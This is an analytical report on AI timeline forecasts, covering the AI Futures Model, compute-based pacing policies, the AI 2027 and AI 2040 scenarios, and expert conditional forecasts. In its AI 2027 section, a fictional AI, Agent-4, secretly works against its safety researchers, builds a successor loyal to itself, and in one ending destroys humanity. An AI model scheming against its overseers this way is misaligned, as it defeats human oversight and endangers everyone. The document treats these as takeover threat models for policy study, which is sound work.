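Long lead times determine part of compute growth years in advance. A new chip factory that takes four to five years to build has to be under way by 2026 to produce chips in 2030 or 2031, and extra money in 2029 can't make up for not having started it. Growth can be slowed more quickly, because a lender can withdraw from a half-built data centre and a government can refuse to connect a finished one to the grid. So for the next few years, the compute already on order is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

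## The AI Futures Model: forecasts conditional on no slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues let the user choose the compute path, and their forecasts stop applying once AI does much of the research. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, supplies its own compute path, and its forecasts continue past the full automation of AI research. It released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and published new forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Until August, its authors disagreed about whether the forecasts allowed for a government slowdown.

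### How the model arrives at a date

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December version, the modellers guess what time horizon such an AI would need and extrapolate METR's measurements to find the effective compute required to reach it. They then simulate how quickly effective compute grows.

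The result differs from extrapolating METR's time-horizon trend over calendar time for three reasons. Growth slows if developers run short of chips, money, energy or recruits, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. At long horizons, each doubling may also be easier than the last and so take less time.

That last assumption can outweigh the others. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The physicist who blogs as titotal criticised a curve of this kind in the model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, because the forecast date hardly changed when he changed the starting horizon. The project defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must go to infinity. But the new model also lets users choose a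 plain exponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, that choice moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if horizons double every four months.

Once AI can do all the coding, the model tracks the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI that matches the best human researcher in taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a developer with one no longer needs human researchers. In the final stage, AI improves itself toward superintelligence. Along the way it becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

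Compute always matters in the model, because even a perfect researcher has to run experiments. With median settings, if better research taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Lasting acceleration would then require more compute or another source of improvement. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the last, which amounts to a software intelligence explosion. A law that only stopped compute from growing would slow AI progress much less in those simulations than in the rest.

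### The compute and labour series

The model takes two inputs from outside, the leading developer's compute and the size of its human workforce. The modellers project both year by year, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that the projected growth slows over time. If an Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, each further year therefore adds less progress towards one. This helps to explain the long tail in the December forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, which ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

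The slower growth also moves the median later. With median settings, the model behind AI 2027 put a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027, while the new model puts it in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference. Counting the compute that experiments need, which the old model left out, adds another year. Correcting the old model's overestimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding adds about two years. New parameter estimates account for the remaining year.

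Nothing that happens in a simulation changes the compute series. The August version relates AI capability to company revenue, but only to help estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, so higher revenue doesn't increase compute. The series was also out of date by August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead calls the inputs rough and says the team hadn't revised them since December, although he now expected more capital spending. The four largest spenders had raised their combined spending plans for the year by roughly $100 billion in the meantime.

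The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip manufacturing or the wider economy. It also has no separate term for training data and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. The forecasters use their judgement to correct for these omissions. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data. He then shortened the time from there to superintelligence, mainly because the model omits hardware automation.

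### Medians through the summer of 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By April it had moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In early August the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

The August update relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2x, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated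 Coder arrives in May 2028.

That calculation does not include spending, chips or policy. A user could represent a compute slowdown only by choosing a doubling time longer than five months, and would have to guess how much longer. The full model does include compute, because its uplift depends on effective compute.

### What the authors had been forecasting

A reader could have taken the December medians either as predictions of when the milestones will happen, allowing for laws, treaties and pauses, or as dates for a world in which nobody slows AI down.

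In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't been clear about this. Their supplementary materials implied that they were adjusting for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them were explicitly assuming the opposite. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the supplementary materials to match.

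The condition is unclear in the new model, but the team was more explicit about it in the model's predecessor. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no significant supply chain disruption.

| Date of forecast | Milestone and median | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2030 (Lifland) | No slowdown, catastrophe or major supply disruption |
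| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: 2027 to 2030 across the team | As fast as technically feasible |

Some of the shift in the forecasts between December and August could therefore come from a change in the question. The effect is probably small, because people who had hardly thought about slowdowns are unlikely to have added years to account for them, but nobody outside the team can check this.

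Lifland and colleagues assumed no slowdown because they think this makes the forecast more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. There is a good case for this, since the team has studied AI research in detail but has no special knowledge of what Congress will do. Readers also know that when a conditional median changes, the forecasters have changed their minds about technology, not politics.

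What readers lose is a date they can plan around. A university choosing which degrees to offer in 2030 wants to know when AI will actually automate the work, and the forecast gives it only one part of the calculation:

P(by 2028) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2028 if none) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2028 if one happens)

If the conditional forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, a reader who expects a slowdown with 40% probability, and thinks it would leave a 10% chance of arrival by then, gets an overall probability of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The forecasters supply only the 50%, so the reader has to find the other two numbers, which make a large difference, elsewhere.

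The project's forecasts, including the 50%, describe what would happen if nobody intervened, however fast AI advanced. In practice, governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly, so the cases without intervention are disproportionately slow ones. For example, if fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments intervene in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones, then progress is fast in just 31% of the cases without intervention. Someone who looked only at worlds where governments hadn't acted would therefore find later dates than the model gives. The model's forecast is the right baseline for a policymaker, but it shouldn't be multiplied by the chance of no slowdown in the formula above.

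"As fast as is technically feasible" is also looser than the 2025 wording. It presumably means that nobody slows development on purpose. A literal reading would require every available dollar to go into AI, as in GATE's $25 trillion plan, but growth in the compute series slows partly because of limits on investment. Even if the phrase excludes only deliberate slowing, it isn't clear whether an export ban, a local refusal to connect a data centre to the grid, or a company's pause after an accident would break the condition.

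### Compute as something a policy can change

The same August update made it possible to estimate part of what the no-slowdown condition leaves out. Earlier versions applied a better algorithm to the leading AI as soon as researchers found it, but a real developer first has to train a new system with it, which takes time and chips. The model now simulates this training run, which makes progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less common.

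Compute is still an exogenous input, but a user can now also reduce it to see what happens if a policy takes compute away from AI development. If a developer normally needs three months to train a new system, the same run would take a year with a quarter of the chips, regardless of what its researchers discovered in the meantime. Researchers would also run fewer experiments, so they would have fewer discoveries to use in training.

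In early August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* used the model to compare ways of pacing AI, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development. It sets out four options for the American government.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | Frontier training stops, though people can still make existing systems cheaper to run |
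| Compute minimums | Use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels |
| Older AI for research | Automate AI research only with systems that finished training at least nine months ago | Faster progress than under the minimums at first, slower later |
| Risk limit | Keep estimated existential risk below, say, 1% a month | The delay depends on what outside assessors conclude |

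The compute minimums leave 5% of compute for capabilities research. The modellers assume that the safety research produces as much capability progress as another 5% would, so the simulated developer has the equivalent of 10%. They start the restriction when the Automated Coder arrives. Starting earlier would delay the Automated Coder but add less time between it and superintelligence, the period when the project thinks extra time is most valuable.

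The nine-month rule limits which AI systems AI researchers can use but does not limit their compute. It has the largest effect if AI would otherwise improve very quickly, because a nine-month-old system would be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should expect the rule to have little effect, which the AI Futures Project sees as a political advantage.

The project thinks all the domestic options together can delay AI milestones by at most about a year. American developers lead Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months, and if American development stopped, China would take about a year to catch up. After that, a Chinese system could be the first to reach a milestone, and an American limit would no longer determine the date. International agreements could delay milestones by years and perhaps decades.

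The one-year figure depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If that is right, slower American progress would also slow Chinese progress, and domestic US limits could last somewhat longer before China took the lead.

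### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the project published much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

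The main reason was METR's investigation at Anthropic, whose findings Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
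| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement means less than it appears to, because every method relies on evidence from one company, and most rely on METR's estimate. The February date is especially fragile. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulations that show a 1.7x speed-up, which are a small and unusually fast minority. If the true speed-up is 1.3x, the bottom of METR's plausible range, they kept the wrong simulations. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May gives later dates.

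Anthropic's redactions also make METR's estimate hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redacted evidence could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think these factors could explain why it had lasted.

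Naam finds slower progress on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, which is evidence to the contrary. His comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. He and METR could therefore both be right about the companies they studied, although it would be surprising if AI doubled the pace of research at one leading developer and barely changed it at another.

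Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that timelines should be shorter but disputes the size of the change. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says METR's report changed his own view only slightly, because the companies had already said much the same thing. He thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot had been ignoring earlier evidence. He also points out that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, and governments or the laboratories could stop the process.

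In the revision, a new estimate of how much AI contributes to research moved the forecasts by a year or more, without any new assumption about spending, chips or policy. So far, errors in estimating that contribution have affected the project's dates more than the fixed compute series, which moved the 2025 median by about a year.

Lifland and colleagues also assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They argue that their forecast makes a pause or a substantial slowdown urgent, so they hope this condition turns out to be false, which suggests they don't think AI's course is fixed. But the condition is missing from the update's subtitle, according to which the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all". It is also missing when Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo making the same prediction. Readers who see only the headline will take it for an unconditional forecast.

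### A 15% cap, and an absolute one

A week later, two of the project's researchers proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors verify the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

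A simple calculation makes the size of the delay plausible. In the example accompanying the proposal, a company without limits uses about 66% of its compute for capabilities research. A cap of 15% cuts this by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 4.5x a year, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2026, its capabilities research regains the original amount of compute after about a year. At 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, this takes 19 months. The calculation ignores the discoveries the company misses in the meantime, which would lengthen the delay.

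The cap also works only if companies comply with it. In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic auditing wouldn't be robust enough against companies with a strong reason to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. At 4.5x annual growth, it would return to its pre-cap level nearly three months sooner.

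Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every milder alternative to switching off the chips needs the same audits. A rule against using the newest AI for research, for instance, fails if a company can break it on chips that nobody monitors. The model's delay estimates assume compliance, so they describe what a policy could achieve with good enforcement.

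Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, but he expects governments to attempt it soon as capabilities grow. If he is right, the no-slowdown condition on the project's forecasts will probably stop holding at some point, though perhaps too late to affect the first milestones.

For the durable regime, Larsen and Dean point to either their colleagues' Plan A, described in the AI 2040 scenario, or an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments prevent its development. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

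This limit is absolute, so a company can't recover its old position by buying more chips. It is also very low, at one-fiftieth of the largest run at the start of GATE's simulation. Better algorithms could still compensate for it. If they kept improving 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one fifty times larger after about three and a half years. The MIRI draft therefore also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence. That ban is harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what a researcher has worked out on paper.

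## AI 2027 and AI 2040: scenarios that branch on a decision

The AI Futures Project's quantitative model gives dates that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project also writes scenarios, which are detailed stories about the coming years in which companies and governments make decisions and face the consequences. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has two endings that depend on a single vote. AI 2040, published in July 2026, describes an agreement that delays superintelligence by ten years. Unlike a fixed spending path, these stories show who makes a decision and what pressures they face.

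### A 6–4 vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and want to go back to an older system, but DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee that includes government officials and OpenBrain's leaders.

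AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on the committee's October vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 in both, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The American government comes to depend on that successor, and in 2030 AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes against continuing, and OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker system, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read.

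The vote has little effect on the timeline. In the race ending, an AI that speeds up algorithmic progress about 250-fold arrives in November 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an AI that provides a 200-fold speedup by February 2028. A timeline model would show a delay of a few months, although humanity survives in only one of the endings.

### What the authors fixed before the vote

Both endings start from the same projection of compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He gets this rate by combining growth in chip production of about 1.65x a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, with gains in chip efficiency of about 1.35x a year. He also expects the leading company to gain a larger share of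 the total, so its compute grows 3.4x a year.

The events of the story barely change this projection. Dean assumes that even when AI does most of OpenBrain's research, it raises the average efficiency of the chips made in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. His projection looks reasonable so far, and perhaps low. He projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide in 2026, while four American companies alone plan $720–740 billion of capital spending, though not all of that is for AI.

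In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a political decision changes who has the compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Because the world's total stays the same, OpenBrain has 2.5x as much compute as before, an increase that would have taken about nine months at a growth rate of 3.4x a year. The leading company's share matters as much as the world total when forecasting what that company can do.

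AI 2027 also fixes many other decisions before the vote. In mid-2026, China's leaders begin to nationalise the country's AI research. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and the President sides with OpenBrain. A month later, American diplomats turn down Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty. The story could have branched at any of these points.

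### Choices that two endings leave out

AI 2027's two endings can't cover most of what its characters might do. Before the vote, OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring. In the slowdown ending, diplomats meeting in December 2027 consider a pause, a joint research project, an international regulator, a war and doing nothing. They do nothing, and the story doesn't explore where the other options would have led.

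The authors say they explored many other branches, and they invited readers to write their own. The project later published another alternative, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain stopped, a rival could reach the same capability about a month later, so a vote inside OpenBrain would have less effect on the date. The importance of the 6–4 vote therefore depends on the earlier assumption that one American company is well ahead.

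The method used to write AI 2027's slowdown ending is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what a slowdown would do. The authors wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead from the same starting point to humans staying in control. Even if nine out of ten votes to slow down would end in disaster, this method would describe the one that didn't. The slowdown ending therefore shows one way a slowdown could go well, but not what to expect after a vote to slow down.

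*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, covers more possibilities than AI 2027. Its five scenarios are called Take-off, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Plateau. In Plateau, AI progress levels off, which no vote by AI 2027's Oversight Committee could cause. The five scenarios differ in both technology and politics, so a reader can't attribute the differences between any two of them to a single decision. This is easier with AI 2027's endings, which share the same history up to the vote, although the way its authors chose the second ending complicates the comparison.

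### Ten more years

The scenario AI 2040 describes a course of action called Plan A. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without Plan A, but American and Chinese decisions delay it to 2040. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wants development that might otherwise take one year to take perhaps a decade, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported at the launch on 9 July.

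Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains how the agreement works. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5%. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can monitor the other. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

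China agrees partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Both countries pause research on AI capabilities while they set up the system. From the early 2030s, they let AI improve again under a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on making more advanced systems safe.

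Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to delay for longer than a decade or two. Arms control agreements often collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find would also let a secret project reach an intelligence explosion, though the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that no inspector could find it. The AI Futures Project therefore chose the length of the delay by estimating how long an agreement could last.

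Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about 5x a year from 2030 to 2033, faster than the roughly 2.5x a year for recent chip sales. From 2034 to 2040 it grows between 1.3x and 2x a year. AI makes this growth possible by speeding up the whole economy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, GDP grows by around 85% in 2032–33, and governments use tradable limits on compute to stop their economies from more than doubling each year.

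The plan restricts algorithms instead. Companies must publish any new algorithms they discover, and a Consortium led by the United States and China decides which are too dangerous to use. AI then improves mainly because developers have more chips. The project prefers this because developers with plenty of compute can build large systems that reason in readable English, while better algorithms may produce smaller systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

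### Testing a policy by writing the story

The project calls its method scenario scrutiny, which Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast. To test a policy, the writer supposes that somebody tries it, then works out year by year how everyone else would respond. Someone can propose a verified slowdown in one page without specifying where the existing chips are or what happens when an inspector finds a violation, but a scenario writer has to answer these questions to continue the story. For AI 2027, the authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments involved.

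Writing a plan out as a scenario can reveal a deadline that a brief statement of the plan leaves out. The two countries plan to locate their chips, but 1.5% remain missing. The deadline becomes apparent when the writer asks what a cheating government would do with the chips it hid.

Plan A stipulates that the American government makes good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. American policy is therefore an intervention variable, and China's response is like an endogenous variable, except that it comes from judgement instead of an equation. A reader who expects China to refuse can point to the step they disagree with, but can't change a number and rerun the scenario.

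One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement criticised the plan by writing another scenario. In it, an Indian company publishes a training method that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use, and India's regulator approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that an ocean data centre harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method, and rolling it back would require the President to confront several other leaders. The reader concludes that regulating algorithms this way could at most halve the speed of progress.

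The reader's story, like Plan A, is not a prediction, but it is plausible and shows how much depends on whether ordinary agencies can judge new algorithms. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a similar gap in relations between the two governments. They can destroy each other's data centres if the agreement fails, but the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before that point. The critique also mentions that others have accused the scenario of "selective optimism". A writer who controls every character can easily be too generous to some of them, and the best protection is for people who dislike the policy to write versions of the story too.

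### Dry tinder

The most detailed objection to Plan A is that if the agreement collapses, AI will improve much faster than it would have without any agreement. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. While the agreement holds, the world accumulates chips and a list of powerful algorithms that nobody is allowed to use. If it breaks down, developers can use all of them at once.

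The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to Plan A's growth in compute. From 2034, it uses 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the middle of the plan's range. It assumes an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available at the start of 2030.

| Agreement breaks down at the start of | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
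| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 5x | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25x | 5 weeks |
| 2033 | 130x | 12 days |
| 2034 | 630x | 4 days |
| 2037 | 2,500x | 37 hours |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 14 hours |

The last rows extrapolate the estimate a long way. Some experiments and training runs take time no matter how many chips a developer has, so a 14-hour explosion is hard to believe. But even if the true effect were much weaker, say a doubling of speed for each tenfold increase in compute, an explosion in 2033 would take about three months instead of a year.

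The agreement still delays superintelligence in this example. If an explosion would have started in 2030 and ended in 2031, a breakdown of the agreement at the start of 2033 moves the end to mid-January 2033, about two years later. But governments and safety researchers then have 12 days to respond to the explosion instead of 12 months. A model that outputs only the date would make the policy look like a success because it leaves out the shorter response time.

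Forethought warns that the race after a breakdown would be faster and involve more competitors, because more countries and companies would have enough chips to take part. It also warns that such a short race makes a breakdown more likely. A government that could build superintelligence in a week has a strong reason to cheat, and one that fears its rival is about to cheat has a reason to go first.

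Whether Plan A is still worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement has a 30% chance of breaking down, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds. Someone who puts the risk at 90% without an agreement and 95% after a breakdown should want Plan A, because it cuts the overall risk to 32%. Someone who puts the risk at only 10% without an agreement, but thinks dry tinder would raise it to 60% after a breakdown, should oppose the plan, because it raises the overall risk to 21.5%. This second person should support Plan A only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 9%. People who disagree about the danger of AI could therefore reasonably disagree about Plan A, even if they agree on how likely the agreement is to hold and how safe AI would be if it did.

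The plan already includes the project's main answer to this problem, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending them permission to continue. If one country cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres before the intelligence explosion can finish.

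Forethought doubts that this would work. If inspectors took several days to detect cheating, the explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might copy its AI to a safe place just before losing its data centres. The threat may not be credible either. Like nuclear deterrence, it relies on fear of retaliation, but if China retaliated against American cheating, it would lose its own data centres too and probably end up further behind. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in the monitored data centres. If both countries lost those, they would have only their stored chips, where the United States has a ten-to-one advantage. China would carry out the threat only if it feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than losing the race.

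Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, at least to begin with, in which governments stop building chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. It favours this plan partly because it is easier to reverse. If better algorithms prove too dangerous, governments can allow more chips, but a government that has allowed thousands of times more compute will struggle to persuade anyone to destroy the extra chips. The drawbacks are that AI's reasoning may become harder to read sooner, and that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

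Another reader of the announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the machines that make the most advanced chips. The reader estimated that rebuilding it would take 10–20 years, which would make the collapse of an agreement much less dangerous. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but was concerned that a secret project with 100,000 chips, insignificant while there are many data centres, might become the most powerful project if they were gone.

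Another reply in the same discussion was that an agreement under which AI doesn't improve also gives up much of the benefit. Under Plan A, highly capable systems spend years working on safety. Without them, the extra years might achieve much less. Despite its criticism, Forethought accepts that these benefits might outweigh the costs it describes, so the disagreement is mainly about how long such an agreement could last.

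### Should a branch have a probability?

Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. The Japanese firm Timewell (2026), which reread the scenario and its supplements on 4 October, gives 3–15% for Plan A and lists another path, Plan D, as the most likely, at 25–50%. Kokotajlo has said that he changed his estimate after the launch, so the lower range for Plan A is probably a revision, although the two ranges may also rest on different definitions of the plan.

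Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 with Plan A and in 2030 otherwise. A 5–20% chance of Plan A then makes the average date six months to two years later but leaves the median at 2030. A forecaster who reports only the median could therefore leave out the most important policy in the scenario without changing the forecast.

Climate scientists have argued about the same question. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, but the report's terms of reference excluded new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC presented all 40 as equally sound and declined to say which were more likely.

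In *Nature* in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to climate scenarios published without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely a danger is, and that if the experts who built the scenarios didn't estimate this, people who knew less would. He also showed that treating every scenario as equally likely didn't solve the problem, because the chance of severe warming then depended heavily on which climate models a user combined with the scenarios.

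Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, refused in the same journal to assign them probabilities. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can often estimate probabilities from repeated observations, but future emissions depend on social and political choices that have no such record. They also worried that probabilities would make expert opinion look more certain than it was and lead people to ignore the remaining uncertainty.

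Later events support Schneider on one point, since many users treated the most extreme of the next set of climate pathways as the expected one. Climate researchers published these four pathways in 2011, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Many studies described it as "business as usual", as if it were what would happen unless governments acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 was a way to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Researchers also like high-emission pathways because the effects of warming are easier to detect in them, so the missing probabilities weren't the only cause.

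Whether a branch needs a probability depends on who is using the scenario. An American president deciding whether to propose Plan A needs to know how China would respond and what would happen if the agreement broke down, not how likely the proposal is. A university planning for 2035 can't influence the decision, so it needs the probability. Publishing a low probability can also make an outcome less likely, because an official who hears that a treaty has a 5% chance may not pursue it. Forecasters would reduce this problem by publishing the probability that governments will sign the treaty separately from the probability that it would work if they did.

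AI 2027 gives no odds for its two endings. Readers have also mistaken the year in its title for the prediction, although the accompanying forecast gave Lifland's later median from the start. In November 2025, the project added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

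## Expert forecasts conditional on a policy

Researchers can estimate a policy's effect by asking experts for two forecasts, one that assumes the policy and one that assumes its absence, and taking the difference. This takes much less work than building a model or writing a scenario, and the experts can draw on whatever they know about technology and politics. However, the true effect may be several times larger than the estimate, or may even have the opposite sign.

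### A workshop on American AI policy

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop that the forecasting platform Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. Experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the organisers turned the most important ones into forecasting questions. About 20 people took part, in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters.

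Several questions concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model plan and act in a loop. Participants worried that such a program might repeatedly improve its own software. They considered banning the open release of powerful models and restricting the API, the interface through which programs use a model. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Chance of the policy by 2027 | Outcome | Without the policy | With it |
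| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API restrictions | 7% | AI programs repeatedly improve their own software | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and a ban on open release | 5% | The same | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on compute | 15% | More than 10 developers at the frontier in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

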